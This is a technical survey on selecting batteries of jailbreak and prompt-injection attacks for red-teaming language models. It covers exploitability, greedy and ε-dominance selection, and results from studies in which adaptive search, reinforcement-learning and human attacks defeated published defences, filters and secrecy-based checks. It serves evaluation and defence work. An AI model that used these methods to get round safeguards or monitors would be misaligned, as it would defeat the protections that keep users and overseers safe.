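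If the team adds G, the defender can ignore E and F, because G is so much worse. Defence 2 does better against G, so the defender always uses it and loses 101 against H. The exploitability rises to 1. If the team adds H instead, the defender always uses defence 1 and loses 101 against G, so the exploitability is again 1.

Drabent and colleagues give the exploitability of E and F as 0 and call the pair optimal. The calculation above gives about 0.05, and the pair that reaches 0 is G and H. The theorem still holds, because it requires only a battery that gets worse whichever attack the team adds. Changing −0.8 to −1 in the table would make the original figure of 0 correct, because the defender would then split evenly.

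A more serious limitation is that the effect is small enough that most teams could ignore it. Payoffs in this game range from −101 to 1. When they are rescaled to success rates between 0 and 1, exploitability rises from about 0.05 percentage points to about 1 percentage point.

Other games show the same effect on a scale that would matter. In this one the entries are success rates:

| | Attack E | Attack F | Attack G | Attack H |
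|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence 1** | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| **Defence 2** | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

An even split between the defences limits G and H to a 55 percent success rate each, which is the game value. A team that tests with E and F chooses that split, so its exploitability is 0. If the team adds G, its best choice becomes defence 2 alone, against which no attack in the battery succeeds more than 10 percent of the time. H then succeeds every time, and the exploitability is 0.45. Adding H instead of G has the same effect with the defences reversed.

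Adding G and H together would do no harm. A team starting again with room for three attacks could also choose E, G and H, a set with an exploitability of 0. The greedy method can't find that set from E and F, because it never removes an attack and evaluates only one addition at a time.

Something similar could happen with real filters. Suppose a company splits its computing budget between a filter for encoded text and a filter for long conversations, and the weak attacks it tests with give it no reason to favour either. Someone then adds a powerful encoding attack to the tests, so the company moves its whole budget to the encoding filter. Its test results improve, but it now has no defence against an equally powerful attack that uses long conversations.

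A team should therefore be suspicious when adding one attack greatly changes the recommended defence, especially from a mixture to a single option. If it has a complete table for its pool, it can compare the old and new defences against every attack in the pool, including those outside the battery. In the second table, the old defence never does worse than 55 percent, while the new one fails completely against H. If the missing attacks aren't in the pool, the team needs to search afresh for attacks on the new defence before replacing the old one. It can also reduce the risk by considering two additions at a time and by allowing swaps.

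### The highest average success rate

The simplest rule, which needs no game theory, is to run every attack in the pool on a range of systems and keep the attacks with the highest average results. This is a sensible way to find attacks that work widely, but an average can hide a system on which the top attacks fail. In the earlier table of six systems and three attacks, the attack with the highest average wasn't in the best pair.

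*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how large this problem can be. The study tested 70 published jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) with up to 120 billion parameters, and used another language model to judge about 12 million responses. On a test set of 1,239 harmful requests, the models complied with about 44 percent when asked directly. The attack with the highest average success rate raised this to 73 percent, but it succeeded only 6 percent of the time on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b.

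Shukla and colleagues compared such attacks with an attacker who learns which ones work on a particular model. The attacker uses bandit algorithms, which balance trying uncertain options against repeating successful ones. For each of 9,036 practice requests, the attacker picks one attack, sees whether it works and adjusts its preferences. This takes 9,036 queries, whereas trying all 70 attacks on every request would take more than 630,000. The attacker then uses these preferences to choose attacks for the test requests.

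Thompson sampling, one of the learners, reached a 49 percent success rate on gpt-oss-20b. Standard Thompson sampling ignores the request's content, so its success rate is a weighted average of the individual attacks' rates. If Shukla and colleagues used that form, at least one attack in the pool must succeed on about half the requests. A battery containing only the attack with the best average would then have a shortfall of more than 40 percentage points on this model, even though the pool already contained a much stronger attack.

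The learners did better still when they could try several attacks on each request. With five different attacks drawn from the learned preferences, the best learner's success rate averaged 97 percent over the 15 models. Reporting only a battery's best single attack therefore understates what a persistent attacker can do. However, part of the increase may come from errors by the judge, whose verdicts matched existing labels on 94.7 percent of a validation set. If the judge wrongly counted 5 percent of failures as successes, independently each time, five failed attempts would produce at least one false success 23 percent of the time.

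Shukla and colleagues also removed the 60 strongest attacks, again ranked by average success. Several learners still reached about 50 percent success using the ten that remained, while random choice among those ten reached about 20 percent. But the models complied with 44 percent of direct requests, so the learners gained only a few points over using no attack. The result suggests that a bad attack can do worse than a plain request. It is weaker evidence that the ten remaining attacks were powerful.

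A team that measures each attack on the right model can still choose a poor one if its sample of requests is misleading. With the learners' budget of about 9,000 queries, a team could run all 70 attacks on 129 requests and keep the one that succeeds most often. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Shukla and colleagues found an ordering of the practice requests in which the attack that did best on the first 129 succeeded on only 5.1 percent of the test set. Thompson sampling, given the requests in the same order, reached 67.2 percent.

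That ordering came from a search, so it shows what can happen in the worst case, not how often it happens. If success rates are similar in the practice and test sets, an attack that works 5 percent of the time should succeed on about 7 of 129 random requests, and one that works 67 percent of the time on about 86. A random sample would almost never rank the weaker attack higher. A team does run this risk if it takes the first requests in a file, because benchmarks often group requests by topic. Shuffling the file first removes most of the risk.

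A team that ranks attacks by average should also check each system's results separately. If the best attack differs between systems, or the attack with the best average does much worse than the best one on some system, the average misses weaknesses that the battery is supposed to find. Results from closely related models are more useful than an average over unrelated ones. When Shukla and colleagues learned preferences on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and used them on the 27-billion-parameter version, they reached 87 percent, two points less than when they learned on the larger model directly. Preferences learned on a small Llama model reached 21 percent on Grok, a commercial model from a different company. They did not test learning on Grok directly, so the lower figure may reflect better safeguards as well as a poor match between the models. For a new system without close relatives,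 the team should set aside part of its budget to try every attack in the pool on a random sample of requests.

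## Choosing attacks with a guarantee

A team with a completed table can do better than these shortcuts. Integer programming finds the best battery for measuring systems, greedy selection comes within a known fraction of the best average, and a condition called ε-dominance limits how badly a defence built from the battery can perform. These guarantees hold only for the attacks and systems in the table.

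### Exact selection

Suppose the table has $r$ systems and $n$ attacks. An integer program is a list of yes-or-no choices with a score and some constraints, and standard software searches for the choices with the highest score. Here $b_j$ is 1 if the team keeps attack $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $y_{ij}$ assigns each system $i$ to a kept attack:

$$\max\ \frac{1}{r}\sum_i\sum_j S_{ij}\,y_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j b_j = k,\quad \sum_j y_{ij} = 1,\quad 0 \le y_{ij} \le b_j.$$

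The score is highest when each system is assigned to the attack in the battery that succeeds most often against it, so the program maximises the average of these best success rates across systems. For the six systems in the earlier table, with $k = 2$, it returns A and B, with a score of 0.90.

To minimise the worst shortfall instead, the team asks for the smallest $t$ that satisfies

$$\max_h S_{ih} - \sum_j S_{ij}\,y_{ij} \le t$$

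for every system $i$. It can also fix $t$, drop the limit on $k$ and minimise the number of attacks. That version suits a team that knows what shortfall it can tolerate but not how many attacks it needs.

The software is useful even when a problem is too large for it to finish. While it runs, it keeps an upper limit on the score of any battery of the chosen size. If the team stops it with a battery that scores 0.62 and a limit of 0.64, they know that no other battery of that size could score more than 0.02 higher.

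### Greedy selection

Greedy selection starts with an empty battery and repeatedly adds the attack that raises the average the most. Write the average as

$$f(B) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_i \max_{j \in B} S_{ij}.$$

On one system, a new attack adds only the amount by which it beats the strongest attack already in the battery. As the battery grows, that amount shrinks or stays the same, and so does its average over systems. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, or diminishing returns. In the six-system table, adding A to an empty battery raises $f$ by 0.475, but adding it to a battery that contains C raises $f$ by only 0.142.

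Diminishing returns lead to a bound. Let $f^*$ be the score of the best battery of $k$ attacks. If the team added all $k$ of those attacks to its current battery $B$, the score would rise by at least $f^* - f(B)$. At least one of them must therefore raise it by $1/k$ of that amount on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each step thus closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap, and after $k$ steps

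$$f(B) \ge \Big(1 - \big(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\big)^k\Big) f^* \ge \Big(1 - \frac{1}{e}\Big) f^* \approx 0.63\, f^*.$$

No fast method can guarantee a better fraction in general unless P = NP.

On the six systems, greedy selection takes C first, because its average of 0.617 is higher than the 0.475 of A and B individually. It then adds A or B, which are equally good, and ends with five of the six systems broken and a score of 0.758. That is 84 percent of the best possible score, above the 75 percent that the bound guarantees for $k = 2$.

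The bound applies to the success rate the battery finds and does not similarly limit the shortfall. In this example, the best battery has an average shortfall of 0 and the greedy one has 0.142, which exceeds any multiple of 0. The bound is still meaningful when success rates are low. If the best ten attacks would find an average rate of 4 percent, ten greedy choices find at least 2.6 percent.

Attacks also differ in how much computing they need, and a long conversation may use fifty times as much as a single message. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026), a study of which benchmarks to run on a new language model, describes the standard remedy. At each step, the tester adds the attack with the largest gain per unit of computing, among those that still fit the computing budget. The tester then compares the resulting set with the best single attack that fits the budget and keeps the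 better one. This reaches at least half the usual fraction, or about 32 percent of the best score possible within the budget. Without the comparison, an attack with a tiny gain that needs little computing could be chosen first, leaving too little for one that needs more but works everywhere.

The same reasoning applies to one system when the team counts the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. Each new attack then adds only the requests that the earlier ones missed. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies this goal with a library of 30 published attacks and up to five attempts per request. Running the attacks in order of their past success rates broke GPT-5.2 on 77 percent of requests. Having a language model choose the order raised this to 79 percent. The model also read the request and a description of each attack, and was instructed to put different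 kinds of attack near the top. A ranking by success rate ignores overlap, so its top five attacks may all work on the same requests. A greedy order avoids this by picking, at each step, the attack that succeeds on the most remaining requests, and the bound above applies to it.

### When the worst system counts

The bound no longer applies if a team judges a battery by its lowest score across systems, because adding an attack can then bring increasing returns. Across the six systems, the lowest score is 0.05 with A alone, 0.05 with B alone, and 0.90 with both. B therefore adds 0.05 to an empty battery but 0.85 to one that already contains A.

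*Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues) gives an example in which greedy selection for the worst system does arbitrarily badly. Adapted to attacks, the example has two systems. One specialist attack always succeeds against system 1 and never against system 2, and another does the reverse. Two weak attacks succeed on 1 percent of requests to either system. Greedy selection picks a weak attack first, because a specialist alone leaves the worst score at 0. No second attack can then raise the worst score above 1 percent, though the two specialists together would have reached 100 percent.

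Other fast methods can't fix this at a fixed battery size. Krause and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best worst-case score, or even a fraction that shrinks exponentially with the size of the problem. They get around the result by allowing a larger set. Their method, called Saturate, works as follows:

1. Choose a target score $c$ for every system.
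2. Cap each system's score at $c$, so that doing better on an easy system earns nothing, and average the capped scores.
3. Add attacks greedily until the average reaches $c$, which happens only when every system has reached it.
4. If this took more attacks than the allowance, lower $c$. Otherwise raise it. Repeat until the range of possible targets is small.

Capping restores diminishing returns, because the capped average has that property even though the minimum doesn't. If the allowance is $\alpha k$, the result is at least as good on its worst system as the best set of $k$. For scores that are whole numbers, such as counts of broken requests,

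$$\alpha = 1 + \ln\Big(\max_a \sum_i F_i(a)\Big),$$

where $F_i(a)$ is the score of attack $a$ alone on system $i$. With 200 requests per system, C would break 740 requests across the six systems, so $\alpha$ is about 7.6 and the method might need 15 attacks to match the best two. Krause and colleagues also prove that a noticeably smaller $\alpha$ is unlikely to be possible for a fast method.

When a battery is scored by its strongest attack, the problem has a simpler version with a better bound. The team picks a threshold, such as 30 percent, and lists the systems on which each attack reaches it. This turns the task into ordinary set cover. For $r$ systems, the greedy algorithm picks at most $1 + \ln r$ times the smallest possible number of attacks, which is about four times for 20 systems. Only rates that appear in the table are worth trying as thresholds.

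These are worst-case figures. In practice, Krause and colleagues ran Saturate with no extra allowance. They used it to place rain sensors among 167 locations in the Pacific Northwest, aiming to reduce the largest remaining uncertainty at any location. Saturate's results were very close to those of a carefully tuned random search, and better with 30 or more sensors. It also ran five to ten times as fast on larger problems. Placements chosen for the worst location reduced average uncertainty about as well as placements chosen for that purpose. *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2008) extended the method to sensors with different costs and to compromises between the average and the worst case. A red team might want either extension.

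### ε-dominance

None of these methods controls exploitability, which depends on the defence that a team builds from its battery. Drabent and colleagues control it through ε-dominance. A battery $P$ ε-dominates an attack $j$ if some mixture of the attacks in $P$ is at most ε weaker than $j$ against every defence. Each excluded attack may have its own mixture, but that same mixture has to work against all the defences.

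Their Theorem 17 states that if a battery ε-dominates every attack, its pessimistic exploitability is at most ε. To prove it, let $x$ be any equilibrium strategy for the defender in the game where the attacker has only $P$, and let $w_P$ be the attacker's success rate in that game. No mixture of battery attacks succeeds against $x$ more often than $w_P$. Now take any attack $j$ and the mixture $q$ that stands in for it. Writing $S_{xj}$ for the success rate of $j$ against $x$,

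$$S_{xj} \le S_{xq} + \varepsilon \le w_P + \varepsilon \le w + \varepsilon.$$

The last step holds because an attacker with fewer options can't do better than one with all of them. So no attack scores more than ε above the game value against the defence. The proof doesn't depend on how the defender chose $x$, so the bound holds even if ties are broken in the worst possible way.

The same ε also limits the shortfall on every system in the table. A mixture can't do better on a system than its strongest attack does, so if the mixture is within ε of the best attack on that system, some single attack in the battery is too. By the minimax theorem, the smallest ε that works equals the worst shortfall over all the systems and all random mixes of them.

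In the six-system table, the battery {A, B} has to stand in for C. If the mixture uses A with probability $p$, it falls short of C by $0.85(1-p)$ on systems 2 and 3 and by $0.85p$ on systems 4 and 5. The best choice is $p = 1/2$, which gives ε = 0.425. The battery {A, C} has to stand in for B, but neither A nor C works on system 6, so ε is 0.85 for every mixture.

We can find the exploitabilities by treating the six systems as defences that a team can choose or mix. The game value is a success rate of 0.475, which the defender achieves by splitting evenly between systems 1 and 6. Against {A, B}, the defender's equilibrium strategies are all the mixes that put half the probability on systems 1 to 3 and half on systems 4 to 6. One of these, the even split between 1 and 6, has an exploitability of 0. Another, the even split between 2 and 4, has an exploitability of 0.425 because C succeeds against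 it 90 percent of the time. Against {A, C}, the defender's only equilibrium strategy is to always pick system 6, and B succeeds against it 90 percent of the time.

| Battery | Smallest ε | Pessimistic exploitability | Optimistic exploitability | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.85 |

{A, B} is perfect for measuring these systems, while {A, C} is very poor. For building a defence, the two are equally bad if ties are broken unfavourably, but {A, B} is perfect if ties are broken favourably. The value of ε equals the exploitability for {A, B} and is twice as large for {A, C}, so ranking batteries by ε can place one above another that is equally exploitable.

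### The two programs

Drabent and colleagues find the battery of $k$ single attacks with the smallest ε by integer programming. In terms of success rates, $b_h$ again records whether the team keeps attack $h$, and $q_{jh}$ is the weight of attack $h$ in the mixture that stands in for attack $j$:

$$\min\ \varepsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_h b_h = k,\quad \sum_h q_{jh} = 1,\quad 0 \le q_{jh} \le b_h,\quad \sum_h q_{jh} S_{ih} \ge S_{ij} - \varepsilon$$

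for every system $i$ and attack $j$. With 70 attacks, there are 70 yes-or-no choices and 4,900 weights.

A second program builds a portfolio whose $k$ entries may be mixed strategies. Entry $z$ uses attack $h$ with probability $q_{zh}$, and the yes-or-no choice $d_{zj}$ makes entry $z$ responsible for attack $j$:

$$\min\ \varepsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_h q_{zh} = 1,\quad \sum_z d_{zj} = 1,\quad \sum_h q_{zh} S_{ih} \ge S_{ij} - \varepsilon - M(1 - d_{zj}).$$

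The probabilities are again at least 0. The large constant $M$ switches off the last constraint when entry $z$ isn't responsible for attack $j$. Each attack must have a single entry standing in for it, because mixtures of entries would require multiplying unknowns together, which would make the program nonlinear.

Because of that restriction, the second program can give a worse bound (a larger ε) than the first, although Drabent and colleagues write that it never does. Take two defences and three attacks. Attack A always beats the first defence and never the second, B does the reverse, and C beats each half the time. An even mixture of A and B matches C exactly, so the first program finds {A, B} with ε = 0. In the second program, two entries must stand in for three attacks, so one entry must cover at least two of them, and the smallest possible ε is 0.25. A team should run both programs and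 keep the better result.

### Why a randomised entry can be worth more

In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, replacing two single gestures with two mixed entries halved the exploitability, from 0.67 to 0.33. Together, the mixed entries include all three gestures, so the defender can't ignore any of them. The defender does best against these entries by playing paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds, which loses an average of 0.33 to an opponent who always plays rock or always plays scissors.

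Under the pessimistic assumption, two entries can't do better than this. The defender always has an equilibrium strategy against them that uses at most two gestures, and any strategy limited to two gestures loses at least 1/3 to some gesture.

In red-teaming, a randomised entry is an instruction such as "for each request, use one of these ten attacks at random". Its cell in the table holds the average success rate of the ten attacks. 200 conversations measure that average about as precisely as they measure one attack's success rate, so the team needs fewer conversations to test a new defence with this entry than with each attack separately. A change in any one attack's success rate also changes the average.

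The same averaging is harmful when a team wants to measure the worst case. If one of the ten attacks always works and the other nine never do, the entry shows 10 percent. The team should record which attack it used in each conversation, although 20 conversations per attack give only a rough estimate of each attack's success rate.

### How the programs did in games

Drabent and colleagues first tested ε-dominance on games with random payoffs between −1 and 1. In 100 games with 5, 10 or 15 strategies per player, the actual exploitability was less than half of ε on average. In games with 25 strategies per player, both programs reached a smaller ε than a greedy method adapted from Cheng and Wellman, and the mixed program did best. The greedy method removes, one by one, the strategies that look most redundant. It can remove both of two near-copies, because each looks redundant while the other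 is still there.

They then used small versions of known games. In Blotto, each player divides coins among three fields and tries to win more fields than the opponent by placing more coins in them. Goofspiel had three cards per player, and Kuhn poker had several bet sizes. The other methods included double oracle and the learned variants of Kubíček and colleagues, listed below as clustered directions. The baseline was random mixed strategies. The table gives the pessimistic exploitability with one, two and three entries. In Blotto, 1 is the worst result and means the opponent wins every time.

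| Method | Goofspiel | Blotto, 6 coins | Blotto, 7 coins | Blotto, 8 coins | Kuhn poker, bet of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pure portfolio, by brute force | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0.33 | 1, 1, 0.50 | 1, 1, 0.33 | 0.07, 0, unfinished |
| ε-dominance, pure | 1, 0.50, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.07, 0, 0 |
| ε-dominance, mixed | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.67, 0.33 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.07, 0, 0 |
| Double oracle | 1, 0, not given | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.07, 0.04, 0.04 |
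| Clustered directions | 0.06, 0.07, 0.01 | 1, 0.98, 0.87 | 1, 0.98, 0.93 | 1, 0.99, 0.90 | 0.26, 0.16, 0.12 |
| Random mixed strategies | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.96, 0.94 | 1, 1, 0.98 | Not given | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

Drabent and colleagues' mixed program matches or beats the best pure portfolio in Goofspiel and in Blotto with 6 coins, but not consistently, as they conclude. In Blotto with 7 or 8 coins, three pure strategies can lower exploitability to 0.50 or 0.33, while both ε-dominance programs stayed at 1. In Goofspiel, the pure program did badly with one entry because many strategies shared the same ε of 1, so it had no basis for choosing among them. The mixed program's perfect score there is weak evidence in its favour, since random mixed strategies did equally well.

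A second measure, on which lower scores are better, uses whichever equilibrium is found by regret matching plus, a common method for solving games. In Blotto with 6, 7 and 8 coins, the mixed program scored 0.24, 0.09 and 0.08 with one entry, better than the best single pure strategy, but 0.33, 0.55 and 0.35 with three entries. The pure program scored 0.75, 1 and 1 with two entries, when about 0.3 was possible, but with three entries it matched the best pure portfolio, at 0.24, 0.15 and 0.18. A battery size that works well for one method can therefore work badly for another.

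In Kuhn poker, the pure program did well at every bet size. But for bets of 2.5 and 3, its published pessimistic exploitability with one strategy is 0, while the published brute-force optimum is 0.12 and 0.17 respectively. No pure portfolio can beat the best one, so at least one figure in each pair is wrong. Results in Oshi-Zumo, a bidding game, were much like those in Goofspiel. The mixed program scored 0 with a single entry, as did random mixed strategies, and double oracle stayed at 1 with all three sizes.

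The programs minimise a bound, which is little help in choosing between batteries when the smallest available ε is large. A team with a complete table can compute the exploitability of any battery directly, so it can generate candidates with several methods, include a few random ones, and keep the battery with the lowest exploitability.

### Building the defence for each choice

Greedy selection has no guarantee when a team has to build a real defence for each choice of attacks, because adding an attack can make the defence worse. But it requires far fewer defences than a full search. To choose four attacks from ten, the team builds 10, then 9, then 8, then 7 defences, for a total of 34 instead of 210.

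Zhou and colleagues reached 0.94 on Ministral-3-8B with four attacks chosen by greedy selection, while the four attacks with the highest success rates scored 0.861. The difference was much larger with only two attacks, where greedy selection scored 0.854 and the two most successful attacks scored 0.572. That was slightly worse than random pairs, which averaged 0.618.

A separate test on Llama-3-8B compared each attack's success rate with the score of a defence built from that attack alone. The rank correlation was only 0.215. Role-play never succeeded on the undefended model but gave the second-best defence of the ten. An attack that appends an optimised string of characters succeeded most often, at 62 percent, but its defence ranked seventh.

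In 90 simulated problems, greedy selection achieved about 83 to 85 percent of the possible improvement over a random set when it chose three or more attacks. The simulations were built to have diminishing returns, which favours greedy selection, so results on real defences could be worse.

### Choosing representative requests and benchmarks

The greedy method also works for choosing requests. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) chose 50 harmful requests to represent 278 from HarmBench, a public collection. They replaced the success rates in $f(B)$ with a measure of how similar two requests are in meaning, so that each of the 278 was scored by its similarity to the nearest chosen request. This score is called facility location, after the problem of placing warehouses near customers. The team chose requests separately within five categories of harm so that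 every category was represented.

Greedy selection scored 0.629 in under a hundredth of a second, compared with 0.631 for an exact integer program and about 0.57 for random selection. Greedy selection therefore reached more than 99 percent of the optimal score here, far above the guaranteed 63 percent. The greedy set also represented its worst-covered request better than the exact optimum did, since the optimum maximises only the average.

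Models may respond differently to prompts with similar wording, so a high coverage score still needs to be checked against results. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, using 18 models and more than 61,000 prompts from 35 benchmarks. Their method used the prompts' text and reference answers to choose 70 to 200 prompts, although they tuned one setting on results from some of the models. The chosen prompts reproduced the models' scores better than those chosen by twelve other methods. Methods that ranked prompts one at a time, for example by difficulty, tended to pick many from the same benchmark.

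Yao and colleagues also warn that an overall score can look accurate because errors cancel. A battery that overstates success on cyber requests and understates it on biology requests could still give the right average, so the team should check each domain separately.

When results from many earlier models are available, a tester can use them instead of text to measure similarity. Smola measured how closely two benchmarks' scores correlate across models. On a knowledge test with 57 subjects and 5,452 models, five chosen subjects explained 92 percent of the variance in the others, but five random subjects explained 89 percent. Selection mattered more when benchmarks differed in their number of questions. With a budget of 1 percent of the questions, benchmarks chosen by gain per question explained 84 percent of the variance, those chosen at random 71 percent, and those chosen without regard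 to length 37 percent.

Selection failed where the data were thin. In one table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, two thirds of the scores were missing. A related selection method would have explained 76 percent of the variance if the estimated correlations had been right, but its predictions for new models were worse than guessing the average. No method did significantly better than random choice. The greedy bound still held, but for a score computed from wrong correlations. An attack table in which most cells are based on eight requests has the same risk.

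Smola also removed whole groups of benchmarks before making the selection, and the chosen benchmarks predicted the missing group no better than random ones did. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) found that 7 of 12 benchmarks were enough for 90 percent coverage of the 12. But when Wang randomly split the 12 in half 500 times, the two halves had different top models in 92 percent of the splits, so high coverage of a list doesn't show that the list covers what matters.

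Benchmark researchers mostly want to predict typical scores, so a benchmark unrelated to all the others is a poor choice for them because it predicts only itself. For a red team, an attack unrelated to all the others may be the only one that breaks some system, as B is for system 6. The team should therefore run coverage methods on the success rates it has, and use text similarity or correlation only where success rates are missing.

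### Systems outside the table

A team with a complete table can use linear programming to find the best mix of the listed defences, and it knows the shortfall on each listed system. It needs a smaller battery mainly for systems it hasn't measured, and the bounds cover those only if they resemble the measured ones. Suppose a new system is similar enough to a measured one that every attack's success rate differs by at most $\delta$ between the two. The highest rate in the pool can then rise by at most $\delta$, and the highest rate in the battery can fall by at most $\delta$, so the shortfall relative to the pool grows by at most $2\delta$.

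A new defence can make $\delta$ large. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, on the first attempt against plain GPT-5.2, ranking attacks by past success came within 3 percentage points of the language model's ranking. When the researchers added a defence that tries to reconstruct the real request behind a prompt, the difference grew to 19 points. The team can measure $\delta$ for the attacks in its battery whenever it tests a new system, but it can measure $\delta$ for the rest of the pool only by running those attacks too.

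## How a real attacker differs from the opponent in the game

Drabent and colleagues analyse a game between two players with directly opposed interests. Each player has a finite list of strategies, knows the payoff of every pairing, and moves once without seeing the other's choice. Real attackers break all of these assumptions. Some of the differences only make the game's results too cautious, but an attacker who can study a system before attacking it can make a good test result worthless.

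### The list, the payoffs and the attacker's motives

Attackers don't have to choose from a list drawn up in advance, even though the maximum message length makes the number of possible attacks technically finite. They often compose an attack after seeing how the system responds to earlier ones.

Neither side knows the payoffs, so an attacker learns them by trying attacks, and a testing team estimates them with a judge that may be badly wrong. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks that use languages with little training data had an average success rate of 96.0 percent when a program matched keywords in the answers, but 2.7 percent when a language model graded them. An error this large could make a useless attack look like the strongest one.

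The game also assumes that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. If a defence holds every attack to a 5 percent success rate, that guarantee applies whatever attackers want. But the assumption may affect which defence to choose. Suppose a cheap attack succeeds on 5 percent of requests against defence 1, and an expensive attack succeeds on 60 percent. Each succeeds on 40 percent against defence 2. A company that must choose one and prepares for the worst case picks defence 2. If nobody would pay for the expensive attack, defence 1 is much better.

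Attackers can also choose which model to attack. By FAR.AI's estimates, a first universal jailbreak cost roughly three times as much on Gemini 3.1 Pro as on Grok 4.5. Someone who only wants dangerous information will use the model that is cheaper to jailbreak, so strengthening one model may move attacks to others instead of preventing them.

An attacker who wants to harm the users of one product has no such choice. These attackers often use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. Their goals also differ. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents against injections that adapted to the agent. When the agent used Sonnet 5, injections that aimed only to change its answer succeeded on 41 percent of tasks, while those that aimed to change something in an application succeeded on 8 percent. A team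 that cares mainly about unwanted actions needs the second figure, which an average would hide.

A released system faces many attackers. They search in different places and can share what works, so their best attack may be far stronger than the best one a single tester finds.

### When attackers can probe the defence

Exploitability assumes that the attacker knows the probabilities in the defender's mix and responds to them. The only thing the attacker doesn't know is the outcome of the random draw.

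A company that releases one fixed system has already made its random choice of defence, and attackers can examine the result. In the minus-identity game, every defence loses to one of the 100 attacks.

The attacker doesn't need to know at the start which defence the company chose. An attacker who tries the 100 attacks in random order needs 50.5 attempts on average to succeed. Asking harmless questions first can be more efficient, because if each answer rules out half of the remaining defences, seven questions identify the company's defence and the first real attack succeeds.

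A company can keep the draw hidden by choosing a new defence at random for every conversation. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.01, whatever the attacker has learned. But an attacker who needs only one success has a 63 percent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. To stop such an attacker, the company also has to limit the number of attempts or notice them and respond.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

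Testers settle a static attack before the test begins, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the system. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. All the attacks follow the same loop: propose some candidates, score the system's responses, keep the most promising candidates and use them to propose better ones. The study used four families:

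- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to attack by rewarding its more successful attempts.
- Search methods have a language model revise earlier candidates, here with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human attackers revise their own attempts. More than 500 people took part in a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

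| Kind of defence | Results of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Above 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% against RPO |
| Training on examples of attacks | 100% against Circuit Breakers, 96% against MetaSecAlign, success in every case tested against StruQ |
| A separate filter | About 90% or more against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% against PIGuard |
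| A check that relies on a secret | 95% against MELON, success in every case against Data Sentinel |

The defences can't be ranked from these figures, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence. The figures do show how little the static results had established. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, the standard static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without any of seven defences, so a team with only those results would have had no basis for choosing a defence. The search attack succeeded in 47 to 81 percent of scenarios, depending on the defence.

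Training on known attacks gave little protection against the search attack. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist prompt injection. This training cut the standard static attack's success rate from 35 percent of scenarios to 5 percent, but it cut the search attack's only from 100 percent to 96 percent. The median number of queries before a success rose from 14 to 37, so the training mainly made attackers take longer.

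Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers, too, gained meaningful protection only from training that kept searching for stronger attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that training on generated attacks fails when they cover too few strategies. The separate set of attacks that a team keeps for testing should therefore include attacks found by a new search.

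Keeping a defense's design secret can make attacks less successful, but only until attackers learn the design. The defense MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden instruction in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search attack reached a 76 percent success rate without any information about MELON and 95 percent with full knowledge of how it works, so secrecy lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points.

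The contest showed how much results depend on the attacker. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison favours the human group because many people tried each scenario, while the search had only one run.

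Nasr and colleagues quickly inspected the attacks that the search found and noticed no completely new strategy. A candidate pool built from known techniques may therefore contain most of the techniques that successful attacks use. The search succeeded because it could adapt these techniques to the system it was attacking.

### Static and adaptive tests in 2026

Several newer studies also ran both kinds of test. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents with deceptive pop-ups, first with fixed text and then with text that a language model revised for up to ten rounds. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) compared ready-made jailbreaks with two adaptive methods, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming. The paper's own defence extracts lessons from successful attacks and adds the relevant ones to the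 model's instructions.

Two other studies tested defences that placed some controls outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks each action an agent proposes against a list of permissions. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested a similar limit on actions combined with a step that removes instructions from untrusted text.

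| Source | System | Static success | Adaptive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BrowseSafe++* | Agent using Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Agent using Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
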